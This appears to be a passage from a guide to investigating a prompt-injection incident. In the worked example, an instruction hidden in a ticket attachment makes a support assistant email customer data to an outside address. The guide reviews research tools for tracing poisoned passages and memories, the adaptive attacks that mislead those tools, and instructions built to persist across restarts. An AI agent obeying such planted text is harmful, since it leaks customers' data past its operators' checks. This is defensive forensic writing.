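Alshammari and colleagues ran 240 exchanges through the official A2A software, with a small language model choosing the actions. Half contained one of six kinds of problem, and the other half were harmless counterparts. The verifier flagged all 120 problems and none of the harmless exchanges, taking a median of 1.6 milliseconds. The researchers had written both the problems and the rules for detecting them, so the perfect score shows that the program applies its rules. They also tested only intact traces and did not systematically alter any after signing, so the claim that the verifier would catch tampering rests on the well-established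 mathematics of hashes and signatures and on the program using them correctly.

### Proof that a record is complete

The guarantee begins when the receipt is signed, so the receipt is still valid if the program missed an event or recorded a false but consistent one. Alshammari and colleagues state this limit and add that a valid receipt does not establish why something happened or who was responsible.

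Suppose the support desk signs its logs in this way, but the logging program crashed for two minutes around 10:42. The log contains no message to the unknown domain, and its signature is valid. The signature shows that nobody has removed the message since the company signed the log, but not whether the program ever recorded it.

Responders have to use a source outside the log to check whether it is complete. If another system numbers the sessions consecutively, a gap in the numbers reveals a missing session, though not a missing step within a session. The mail server's records are a stronger check. If the server delivered three messages to the unknown domain but the trajectory log contains only two send requests, either the log has a gap or somebody used the assistant's token directly. The comparison doesn't show which, but it keeps the company from reporting only two leaks.

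Someone could also replace a trace with an older one that carries a genuine signature. Alshammari and colleagues suggest comparing the receipt with an independent record of the expected root, which the company should store where the agent has no access.

### Copy first or contain first

*First Hours* puts containment before copying evidence, the reverse of the Coalition for Secure AI's advice. Its responders first revoke the agent's credentials at the services that accept them. If that is not enough, they disconnect the network, then suspend the process, and kill it only as a last resort. They then copy the evidence, starting with whatever would disappear first.

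No measurements support either order. AI Investigations describes its playbook as version 0.1, written from public accounts of incidents and not yet tested in real ones. The coalition also tells responders to contain an incident without destroying evidence, so the two disagree less than their lists suggest. The order matters when a containment measure would erase evidence or when the harm would continue while responders copy it.

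The support desk's assistant was leaking about 1.2 records an hour. If copying its memory and index takes 20 minutes and the mail isn't held, the company should expect about 0.4 more leaks. The hold at the mail server should therefore come first. After that, a short delay does little harm, so the assistant's memory can be reset once the copy is finished.

| Situation | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
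| Harm continues, and a measure outside the agent can stop it | Contain, then copy | Holding mail, making the database refuse a token |
| Harm continues, and only killing the process will stop it | Kill it, after a screenshot if that takes seconds | An agent deleting files on a machine that nobody can disconnect or suspend |
| Harm has stopped, and the next measure would erase evidence | Copy, then act | Resetting memory, clearing saved answers, restarting |
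| Evidence will expire without anyone acting | Copy it early, alongside containment | Logs with a 24-hour limit |

Revoking credentials can affect the evidence if the agent keeps running. The agent adds each refusal to its prompt and tries something else, and if the prompt gets too long, the program may replace it with a summary. Responders should therefore suspend the process soon after revoking its access. A copy of the process's memory may contain tokens and customer data, so it needs the same protection as a password file.

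Memory matters less at the support desk than for a long-running agent. If a session lasts three minutes, about eight are in progress at any moment, and nearly all of the 12 exposed sessions had probably ended before the alert, so their logs are the main evidence. A coding agent that has worked on one task for hours may hold in memory the only copy of what it read earlier.

With a hosted agent, the customer has no process to suspend. AI Investigations recommends sending the provider a preservation request the same day, naming the account and the period, because providers may keep logs for 30 days or less. It also recommends recording the exact model version, since providers can update models without notice. Responders should calculate a fingerprint for every file they copy and record who did what and when. Staff who witnessed the incident should write down what they saw before comparing notes.

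### Gaps in commercial products

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI, its cloud AI services. Investigators first find out who used which service and when, then which files and other resources the service read, and finally whether any alerts match that activity. Microsoft presents this as a way to establish what happened and its impact.

Copilot's audit logs do not store the full text of prompts and responses, TechInformed reports. They list the files that Copilot read, which is enough to count exposed interactions, but they do not contain the sentence that redirected the model. To find the text, investigators have to use eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for searching stored content in legal and internal investigations, or another product, DSPM for AI.

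The playbook also requires licences for four Microsoft security products, and setting it up requires a senior administrator's permissions. A company that buys a missing product after the incident may have no records from the time of the incident. Some agents let people use them without signing in, which makes it harder to attribute an action to a person.

A company can find gaps in its logs with little effort by trying to rebuild one of yesterday's sessions from them. If nobody can produce the prompt, the retrieved passages and the final action for an ordinary session, they will not be able to do so after an attack.

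### Privacy and the length of time to keep logs

Full logs are a privacy and security risk because the support desk's prompts contain customers' letters, addresses and order histories, and sometimes a password that somebody pasted into a ticket. Office 365 IT Pros' *Can Microsoft 365 Copilot Access Archive Mailboxes?* raises a similar concern about Copilot's diagnostic logs, which reveal sensitive information to administrators. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an unresolved conflict between the extensive logging that investigators need and the data-protection principle of collecting no more than necessary.

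Evidence from an incident can include the authentication tokens that the agent used, but a log of working tokens would be worth stealing. Recording each token's identifier or fingerprint instead lets investigators trace its use without storing a credential that someone could log in with.

The company can limit the privacy risk by keeping full text for a short period and extending that period only for sessions under investigation. At first, it should extend the period for all 400 of the morning's sessions. A session may turn out to have saved the instruction in shared memory, which would mean that far more than 12 sessions were exposed. Without the extension, the company may have deleted the other logs by then.

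The main log-retention duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers, who supply such systems, have a matching duty. In July 2026 the EU postponed both duties by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act's dates in *Article 113*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls the new timetable the most important change in practice.

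| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |

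The 2028 date comes from a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The third duty, in Article 73, formally applies now, but the postponed part of the Act includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so few providers may have to file such a report before December 2027. A company in doubt should ask a lawyer. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template. According to AI Investigations, the draft gives providers 15 days to report most serious incidents after becoming aware of them, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for the most widespread incidents or those affecting critical infrastructure.

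A support assistant that answers questions about parcels and refunds is probably not high-risk, but its three emails may still contain personal data. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict deadlines for reporting breaches of personal data. Those deadlines apply regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period could end before anybody recognises a compromise built up gradually, for instance through a series of small changes to an agent's memory. Companies whose agents have long-term memory therefore have a reason to keep the history of that memory longer than their chat logs, and a list of changes to saved notes takes far less space than a full set of prompts.

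### Proposals for reporting agent incidents

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They mainly propose recording both what the design allowed and what happened. A report would list the tools available and the tools used, how far the agent could act alone and how far it did, and which agents were in the design and which took part. It would also trace each delegated task back to the person or agent who started it. For the support desk, the report would record that the mail tool could write to any address and, separately, that it sent three messages.

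The list is preliminary, and nobody has yet tested whether investigators given a report in this form reach better conclusions. The paper also leaves open which items should be mandatory and how much activity before and after the incident a company should log.

One proposal separates the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses, because an attacker might cause an incident at a competitor just to force it to publish confidential details. Standard reports would use fixed categories instead of free text, and courts or people trying to reproduce the incident could get more detail. The categories would have to be broad enough that no combination identifies a single company. The proposal cites EU aviation rules, which combine compulsory reports with protection for the people who file them and the removal of identifying details.

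Another company would need the wording of the instruction and the outside address, not just categories, to search its own index for the same attachment. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sharing such technical indicators after removing personal data. This sharing could happen separately from the formal report.

Article 73 would not fill this gap even if it applied to more systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise triggers the duty to report only if it leads to harm. If the support desk's mail hold had stopped all three messages, the incident could have gone unreported, even though the attachment might have been just as dangerous to other companies.

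### Letting an AI tool read the logs

The logs of the 12 exposed sessions contain the hidden instruction word for word, because a log without it would be poor evidence. If a responder asks an AI assistant to summarise them, the instruction reaches another model, perhaps one with access to the responder's mailbox. That assistant could then email details from all 12 sessions to the outside address, a larger leak than the original three messages.

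The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using AI to analyse and summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can target such tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment. Pustozerova and colleagues see the same danger in agents that write or analyse incident reports. A model that reads the logs should have no mail tool, no credentials and no network access, and its output should appear as plain text so that the reader's browser does not load an image from the attacker's server.

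Isolating the model prevents a leak, but its summary of the logs can still be wrong. For example, the model might omit a session because an injected line describes it as a routine test that needs no review. Responders should count sessions with an ordinary text search of the retrieval traces, because a text search does not act on injected instructions. A model can then help sort the results, as long as somebody checks its conclusions against the log entries.

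The assistant can also retrieve the evidence files. If a responder attached the logs to an internal incident ticket and a colleague later turned attachment indexing back on, the hidden instruction would return to the index, this time in a file from the company's own security team.

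## Finding the content that caused the change

Session 272 wrote to the unknown domain within a minute of retrieving five passages, one of them from attachment 88. If a text search finds the outside address in the passage from attachment 88 and nowhere else in the prompt, few responders would investigate further. But an attacker can split an address into pieces or spread an instruction over several files, and then responders need a way to test which text was responsible.

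### Four questions about attachment 88

| Question | Evidence | Answer at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages were present? | Retrieval trace and logged prompt | Five, including one from attachment 88 |
| Which passage caused the action? | Repeated runs with and without it | Probably the one from attachment 88 |
| Where did it enter? | Indexing records and the application's code | Automatic indexing of ticket attachments, at 09:00 |
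| Who put it there? | The account behind the ticket, and evidence from outside the AI system | Unknown |

A passage can appear in every affected session without having caused the change. Suppose the company's refund page was among the five passages retrieved in 80 of the morning's sessions, including all 12 that retrieved the attachment. All three sessions that sent mail to the unknown domain had therefore read the refund page. But 68 sessions read it without the attachment, and none of them sent mail to that domain. This comparison takes almost no effort, but it works only if the two passages sometimes appear separately.

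The third question can have more than one answer. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the injection source, such as a web page containing the instruction, from the injection point, the line of the agent's log where that content entered its prompt. In session 272 the injection point is the document search at 10:41:50. The attachment had entered the company's index at 09:00, and the company has to close that entry point.

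### Removing one passage and running the agent again

A counterfactual test compares the agent's behaviour with and without a passage in its prompt, keeping everything else the same. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deletes one of ten retrieved documents and replays the run from that step with the other nine, reusing the logged earlier steps.

Rerunning the whole conversation from the customer's first message would be a poorer test. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that full reruns are expensive and hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method holds everything constant up to one decision, edits only the text the model sees at that point, and samples the next action several times from each version.

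The responders at the support desk could do the same on a copy of the system that cannot reach live services:

1. Rebuild the prompt from which the model requested the 10:42 message.
2. Ask the model for its next action 20 times, and count the requests to write to the unknown domain.
3. Delete one passage, leave its place empty, and ask 20 more times.
4. Put the passage back and repeat step 3 for each of the other four.

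They leave the place empty because the passage ranked sixth would otherwise move up, and it might be a copy of the same text. The measure of each passage's effect is

*effect* = *rate with the passage* − *rate without it*

Suppose the model requests the message in 5 of 20 runs with the full prompt and in none of 20 runs with the passage removed from the attachment. If the passage made no difference, all five requests would fall in the first group about 2.4% of the time. This suggests that the passage matters, but testing five passages raises the chance that at least one will produce such a result by luck. With 40 runs of each kind and 10 requests, all in the first group, the probability falls to about 1 in 2,000. Twenty runs without a request also don't show that the remaining text is safe, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

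Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a stricter version to study ordinary mistakes by agents. They restore the environment to the moment before a chosen step, check that every earlier result matches the original, replace one action and run the agent from there five times. They then subtract the success rate of five control runs with the original action, because an agent sometimes recovers on a second attempt without help.

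They also discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs, keeping only those whose original outcome recurred in at least 80% of replays. Session 272 would miss that threshold if its passage triggers the message only a quarter of the time. Responders have to investigate the incident they have, so they need more replays.

### Cases in which the removal test misleads

| Situation | Result of removing one text | Better test |
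|---|---|---|
| Two passages each contain the whole instruction | The rate barely changes, so both look harmless | Remove both together |
| Two passages each contain half of it | The rate drops for either, so both look guilty | Read them, and test each alone |
| The action depends on harmless data, such as the customer's record | The rate drops, so the record looks guilty | Read the text for anything that directs the agent |
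| The agent has already copied the instruction into its notes | The rate barely changes | Restore an earlier point, before the copy |

The first two cases are why combinations need testing. Five passages have 32 possible combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 640 runs, compared with 120 for the full prompt and five single removals. Starting by removing all passages from the same source at once, such as every ticket attachment, takes fewer runs.

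Yao and colleagues also raise the objection in the third row, that counterfactual methods report legitimate operations as possible sources because those operations also affect the harmful action. If the assistant had never looked up the customer's record, it would have had nothing to leak, but the record contained no instruction to leak anything.

If the provider has updated the model since the incident, the full prompt may no longer produce the message. The rate is then zero with or without the passage, so the test can't show whether the passage caused the message. If the new model still follows the passage, the difference between the two rates is good evidence that the text can redirect an agent, but weaker evidence that it redirected the model running at 10:42. Investigators therefore need to run the unchanged prompt on the same day as the edited ones, rather than rely on an old failure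 rate from the logs.

### AgentSentry, a causal check before each action

Some defences run a similar test while the agent is working. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs after a tool returns output and before the agent's next action takes effect. It compares up to four versions of the prompt without carrying out any of the actions the model proposes in response.

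| Version | User's request | Content returned by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Original |
| B | Replaced by a question: does this content try to direct the agent? | Original |
| C | Replaced by the same question | Suspected instructions deleted |
| D | Original | Suspected instructions deleted |

The answer to version B quotes the suspected instructions word for word, and the program deletes them to make C and D. The most important comparison is between A and D. If the assistant proposes the outside message in A but not in D, the proposal depended on the deleted text, since the customer's request was the same in both. The main alarm requires this difference and also an action that appears in B but not in C. Two other rules detect a gradual shift over three tool results and an instruction that the agent acts on later. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned content.

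The researchers tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, an average of 26% to 39% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. It wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 of the 97 harmless tasks per model (about 2% to 5%).

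AgentSentry did worse on harder tests. When the injected text had to survive longer chains of steps or pass through memory, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and the program interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks. The researchers also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, the program stopped 17.

The two attacks that survived planted a false fact instead of an instruction. At the support desk, for example, an attachment might state that the customer has a new email address, and the assistant would then write to the attacker while trying to do its job properly. Deleting instructions wouldn't help because the attachment contains none. Deleting the whole passage, as in the removal test, would show that it caused the change.

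AgentSentry increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 seconds to 38. It runs each version once, with settings that make the model's output as repeatable as possible, and treats a single difference as evidence. That is reasonable for a check before every action, but it is weaker than 40 repeated runs after an incident. A company that already has such a program could still start its investigation with the text the program deleted.

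### RAGForensics, which judges passages one at a time

The removal test needs a shortlist because testing all 200,000 passages with 20 runs each would take 4 million runs. A retrieval trace supplies one, but the attacker may have planted more copies that ranked just below the top five.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics to search the index from the top down. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

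1. Retrieve the five passages nearest to the question.
2. For each one, ask a language model whether the passage tries to induce the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. Set aside every passage that the model judges guilty.
4. Retrieve the nearest five from what is left, and judge again.
5. Stop when the model has judged five passages harmless.

If the judge is right, the first round of the search "refund for late parcel" would set aside the passage from attachment 88, and the sixth-place passage would move up. If the judge finds that passage harmless, five harmless passages remain and the search ends after six different passages. If it is a copy, the search goes on to the seventh.

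The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. They planted five poisoned passages for each question, using two attacks based on false information and one based on injected instructions, and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

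Two adaptive attacks targeted the judge. One added a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer, and the other put the correct answer inside the poisoned text. The worst miss rate rose only to 4.7%. A much simpler method is to ask the system's own model to name the passages behind its answer. This did about as well on injected instructions, with 99% to 100% correct, but was only 83% to 91% correct on false information.

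RAGForensics needs read access to the whole document store, a working copy of the search and an honest report of the wrong answer. *TracLLM* (2025), which describes a similar tracing method, notes that such reports can come from users, fact-checking systems, attack detectors or developers. The model itself may also cause an error. RAGForensics checks for this by removing the passages it identified as the cause and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer returns, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it, though a missed passage would give the same result. The method cannot trace attacks that aim to produce random errors, because the wrong answers give too little indication of which text to look for.

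### "Who Taught the Lie?", which scores them together

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on RAGForensics, tested it on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 79% of the passages poisoned by one such attack, Phantom, on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the poisoned text that mislead the judging model. Because that model reads the attacker's text, it can be misled in the same way as the agent it is investigating.

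RAGOrigin first narrows the search instead of asking a model for a verdict on each passage. It ranks the whole store by similarity to the question and gives the model the first five passages, then the next five, and so on, checking each time whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops when half the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce the answer. If the first group reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search is narrowed to ten passages.

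Each of these gets three scores. The first is its similarity to the question in the index. The second measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and the third how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three on a common scale and averages them:

*responsibility* = (*similarity* + *relevance* + *influence*) / 3

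A standard clustering procedure then divides the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted.

The tests covered 15 attacks and seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts. In the main comparison, which used nine attacks on five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless passages and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. The narrowing step makes that false-positive rate tolerable. At a 3% rate, checking 200,000 harmless passages would wrongly flag 6,000, while checking ten would wrongly flag about one every three investigations.

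Three adaptive attacks added a harmless passage, poison aimed at another question, or a string of characters chosen to lower its scores to the poisoned text. On Natural Questions, false positives rose to at most 4% and the reported miss rate stayed at zero. ContextCite, which estimates each passage's influence by leaving out parts of the prompt, classified only 64% to 76% of passages correctly on the same data.

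RAGOrigin needs much the same as RAGForensics, plus a small language model whose word probabilities the company can read. It also assumes that poisoning caused the error. Its last step always divides the passages into two groups, so it would label some of them as poisoned even in a clean index.

In these experiments, the planted passages produced the attacker's answer for at least 69% of questions, but at the support desk, attachment 88 produced a message in one of four exposed sessions. RAGOrigin queries the model once per group while narrowing, so it could easily miss the attack in the first five passages. Both methods also start from a wrong answer, not from an action such as sending mail. *AttnTrace* (2025) is closer to the support desk's situation. It traced a health-records agent's harmful actions to three malicious texts planted in its memory, with high precision even though the agent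 retrieved 50 texts at a time.

### Origin, which finds the entry point in the code

Once responders know that a poisoned document came from the knowledge base, someone still has to find the code that let it in. Cai, Kim and Liu built a tool for this called Origin (unrelated to RAGOrigin), described in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026). They define the entry point as the function call whose result first brought the malicious data into the application, and identify it by the call's name, file and line number.

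Their motivating case is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports. A user complained that one report contained false information. The log listed the question, the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model, so an analyst could rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, leaving only the knowledge base. But the log did not record individual function calls, and the source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted data. Using the log to exclude irrelevant parts of the program still left 1,518. Checking these by hand would take about 25 hours at one minute per call.

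Origin connects what the agent was doing with the variables in the code. It first uses taint analysis to follow the result of every such call from variable to variable through the program. It then groups the program's functions by the information they handle. One group reads and writes memory and stored documents, another deals with outside sources and the language model, and a third assembles prompts.

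The analyst can then check whether data from stored documents reaches the prompt and whether data from the prompt reaches the output. In the GPT-Researcher case, the first query narrowed the search from 7,284 points in the data flow to 2,213. A second, more precise query led to the line that loads a document from the knowledge base.

If the log recorded which file that line loaded, the analyst can name the poisoned file. Otherwise, Origin has identified only the line, but the developers at least know where to add a log entry for next time.

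Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight attack incidents in five applications (GPT-Researcher, Quivr, aider, MetaGPT and SWE-agent). It led to a single, correct entry point in each incident. The first query reduced the data flow that the analyst had to consider by 64% to 94%. Of three existing code analysers, two failed on all eight incidents and the third succeeded on one, even though the researchers had given them the right start and end points.

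One Quivr case resembles the support desk case. The attacker uploaded a file through the ordinary user interface, the application stored it, and a later session retrieved it. The analyst had to trace storage and retrieval separately and then connect them.

Origin needs the application's source code, a log of what the agent did and a table in which the developers label the functions that touch outside or internal information. In the five applications, between 2.4% and 8.9% of functions needed a label. The case studies describe the researchers' own experience with the tool, so they give little idea of how an analyst new to it would manage. Origin also misses some calls that frameworks such as LangChain make indirectly.

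Origin's main limit is that it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses the next step at run time, because the source code alone does not determine which tool brought in the malicious data. SWE-agent is a partial exception because the entry point and the harmful effect both lay outside its loop. The support assistant chooses its own steps, so Origin would not cover its sessions. The software that adds ticket attachments to the index follows a fixed order, so Origin might work there.

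### AgentTracer, for agents that choose their own steps

Investigators have to rely more on the trajectory log for agents that Origin excludes. AgentTracer starts with an action already recognised as wrong. It finds the user request before that action and expands it into a list of permitted operations, targets and conditions. It marks each tool call that falls outside the list, then follows the marked calls backwards. If the chain begins with outside content, the tool reports an injection and the log line where the content came in. Otherwise, it treats the action as a possible mistake by the agent.

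An example from Yao and colleagues shows why the whole chain matters. A user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a GitHub repository. A hidden instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read the user's mail, verify the account and clear its own memory. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory would leave the attacker's key in place.

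The researchers mixed logs of successful attacks with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer found the correct injection point in 94% of 600 attacks. On a separate sample of 100, it again found 94%, while the coding agent Codex found 70% by reading the raw logs. Two tools that use counterfactual tests found 40% and 70%. The researchers had to rebuild some of the competing tools from published descriptions, so the true gaps may be smaller.

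AgentTracer uses the model's written reasoning to connect one tool call with the next. When the researchers linked the calls by time order instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another 100 attacks. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower than the headline figure for companies that receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. AgentTracer also finds only attacks that led to a tool call, so it would miss one that only produced a false answer to a customer.

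### Who put the text there

None of these tools identifies a person, including the one in "Who Taught the Lie?". In the MetaGPT incident, one agent wrote a specification file, an attacker altered it on disk, and a second agent read it. Origin correctly found the line that read the file. An investigator would need the computer's file access records to find out who changed the file.

At the support desk, the indexing records trace attachment 88 to a ticket, and the ticket to a customer's account. The account's owner may be the attacker, or may have forwarded somebody else's document without seeing the hidden line, or an intruder may have used the account. Login records, the original email and the file's metadata can make one explanation more likely, though an attacker can forge metadata. Even the full text of an injection may not be enough to identify its author. In the Cline case, Bargury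 recovered the text but could not name who wrote it.

The responders should contact the customer as a possible witness, not a suspect. They can search the index for other files from the same account and for the same text in files from other accounts. If several unrelated customers sent the same attachment, they probably received it from a common source, and other companies may have received it too.

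## Removing harmful content and restoring service

Once the support desk's responders know that attachment 88 carried the instruction that changed the agent's behaviour, an engineer can delete the file in seconds. Deleting it does not remove the three messages from the stranger's mailbox, and the instruction may remain in a saved note or in the second agent's memory.

Removal means deleting the harmful content and whatever the system made from it. Rollback means returning a store, such as the index or the memory, to an earlier saved version. Restoration means giving the service back the tools, sources and credentials that responders took away. A company can do one without the others, for example by rolling back the index while the harmful content remains in memory.

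Resetting a conversation changes only the prompt. It removes the attachment, but it doesn't recall a sent message, correct a delivery address that the second agent changed, or delete a note saved during the session. A reset can also add to the damage, because the model loses its record of what it has done. For example, an assistant that restarts a ticket from the beginning may queue the same refund twice.

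### Copies that outlast the file

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that one fact may be stored in logs, summaries, embeddings, saved prompts and shared memories at once, so it treats deletion as a cascade across all these places.

| Where a copy can survive | How it got there | How it reaches a model again |
|---|---|---|
| Other passages in the index | The attachment became several passages, or another customer sent the same file | A search retrieves it |
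| Summaries and saved notes | A model rewrote what it had read | A later session loads the note |
| Saved answers and search results | The program stored them for reuse | The program returns them |
| Another agent's memory | A queued job carried the text | That agent loads it, or writes it back to a shared store |
| Backups, database history and free disk space | Ordinary deletion does not overwrite them | Somebody restores them |

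*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured how much information survives deletion. The experiment planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had a language model write summaries and facts from them, and then deleted the messages containing the secrets. Someone with every file and the current keys could still recover 70 of the 71. Giving each message its own encryption key and destroying that key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied them into its notes. The paper also found that mem0, an open-source memory tool, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

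An injected instruction in a backup does nothing until somebody restores it, so responders can start with the copies that still reach a prompt, whereas a privacy deletion fails if any readable copy remains. Summaries are the most urgent. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting only the original record had no measurable effect on the residue in summaries. Rewriting the summary from cleaned records, deleting it, or replacing the affected passage with a redaction marker each reduced the residue to zero.

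Deleting a record can leave its content in summaries made from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a secret code in an agent's memory, building a summary, deleting the original record and asking for the code. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave the code in about two thirds of cases, and never in matched runs where the code had not been in memory. The summary was a plain copy of the records, so it was bound to contain the code. A harder test stored only the code's three parts and the rule for joining them, and three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for the attacker's full address could therefore miss a memory that holds the address in pieces.

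### Notes written by exposed sessions

Reading the assistant's notes will not reliably show which ones came from the attachment, because the model may have paraphrased it. Ameur and colleagues use a cautious rule that treats a note as derived from everything in the prompt when the model wrote it. Under this rule, any note saved by one of the support desk's 12 exposed sessions is suspect, as is any note saved by a session that loaded a suspect note. Guessing a note's sources from similar wording is less work but can miss a detail that the model copied from elsewhere.

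The cautious rule also discards harmless notes. If a note draws on *f* earlier texts, and a share *p* of all texts is bad, the chance that the note is unaffected is roughly (1 − *p*)^*f*. In experiments by Ameur and colleagues, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. At the support desk, where the share is 3% (12 of 400 sessions), a summary of 20 sessions would have a 54% chance of being unaffected if exposure were random, and a summary of 100 sessions less than 5%.

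If one session had saved the instruction to a shared memory at 10:00, the rule would cover every note saved since then and the notes from the few sessions exposed earlier. Restoring the whole memory to its state before 09:00 would be simpler than deleting these notes one by one, and would lose little more.

Ameur and colleagues propose a scheme that avoids the search. Each note's encryption key depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable. With the scheme in place, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered. A company would have to install it before the incident, and the scheme cannot recall text that has already left the system.

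### Instructions built to stay in memory

Planted content can survive both continued use and restarts, so it is not safe to wait for the assistant to discard it. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planted memories that kept working through 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, while the agent merged, updated and discarded its stored memories. Merging reduced the agent's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81 but left the attack's success rate high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on OpenClaw, an instruction written to the agent's startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials.

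Memory attacks also occur outside laboratories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a growing number of attempts to plant promotional content in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The same method could plant other instructions. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical delayed attack much like Chu's example, except that the assistant saves nothing until a later message triggers the document's hidden instructions. Copilot's audit logs record memory updates, so investigators can search for the write even if the document is gone.

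Several research tools try to remove only the bad memories. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspicious memories by how much each one affects the harmful behaviour and how unusual it looks compared with the others. Removing the top-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success in question answering and in longer interactive tasks. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes letting suspicious memories fade gradually, because they are mixed with useful knowledge. That might suit routine maintenance, but during an incident a malicious instruction can still make the agent send email while it fades.

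Deleting bad memories may not correct work already based on them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which three poisoned memories all supported the same wrong answer. Several methods deleted them but still produced a wrong answer, and a full reset failed because it also discarded useful context. The paper's method deleted the three, kept the harmless memories and reran the affected steps, which produced the right answer. This was one case, chosen as an illustration, but it is a reason to redo affected tickets as well as clean the memory.

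### Deleting selected records or rebuilding the store

The Coalition for Secure AI has a sample playbook for memory-injection attacks. After suspending access to the suspect memory, analysts compare it with earlier harmless records to confirm the attack. They then "delete or re-label" the malicious records, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack affected its planning. The last step is to log the incident. The playbook has no step for finding summaries made from the deleted records or for testing the result.

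Relabelling is the weaker of the two options. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an agent to act. Two configurations returned the revoked policy, one by default and the other only with a changed setting. In both, the revoked policy ranked above its replacement, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). When the revoked record was an instruction to grant access, agents followed it in 115 of 180 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the overall rate only to 37%, because the prompt did not show which fact was superseded. A filter that withheld revoked records at retrieval reduced it to zero. A company that relabels records to preserve evidence therefore needs to check that its search excludes them.

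Rebuilding starts from a known-good state, a saved version shown to predate the compromise. Responders should search the backup for the instruction, the outside address and other files from the same account, and not rely on its date alone, because the customer may have sent a similar attachment a week earlier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends reconstructing memories and indexes from records whose origin is known, instead of restoring the whole database. It also recommends reinstalling skills and plug-ins from approved versions, listing startup scripts explicitly, and keeping one backup that no agent's credentials can change.

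| | Selective deletion | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | A complete list of harmful records and their derivatives | A clean starting point |
| Loses | Little, if the list is accurate | Useful notes and passages added since the starting point |
| Fails when | A paraphrase or copy is missing from the list | The starting point already contains the instruction |
| Suits the support desk for | The attachment's passages, if the traces are complete | Shared memory, saved answers and search results |

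Rebuilding the index may not take long. If the embedding model converts 100 passages a second, it can convert all 200,000 in about 33 minutes. Staff would need longer to check the ticket attachments, so the first rebuilt index can leave them out.

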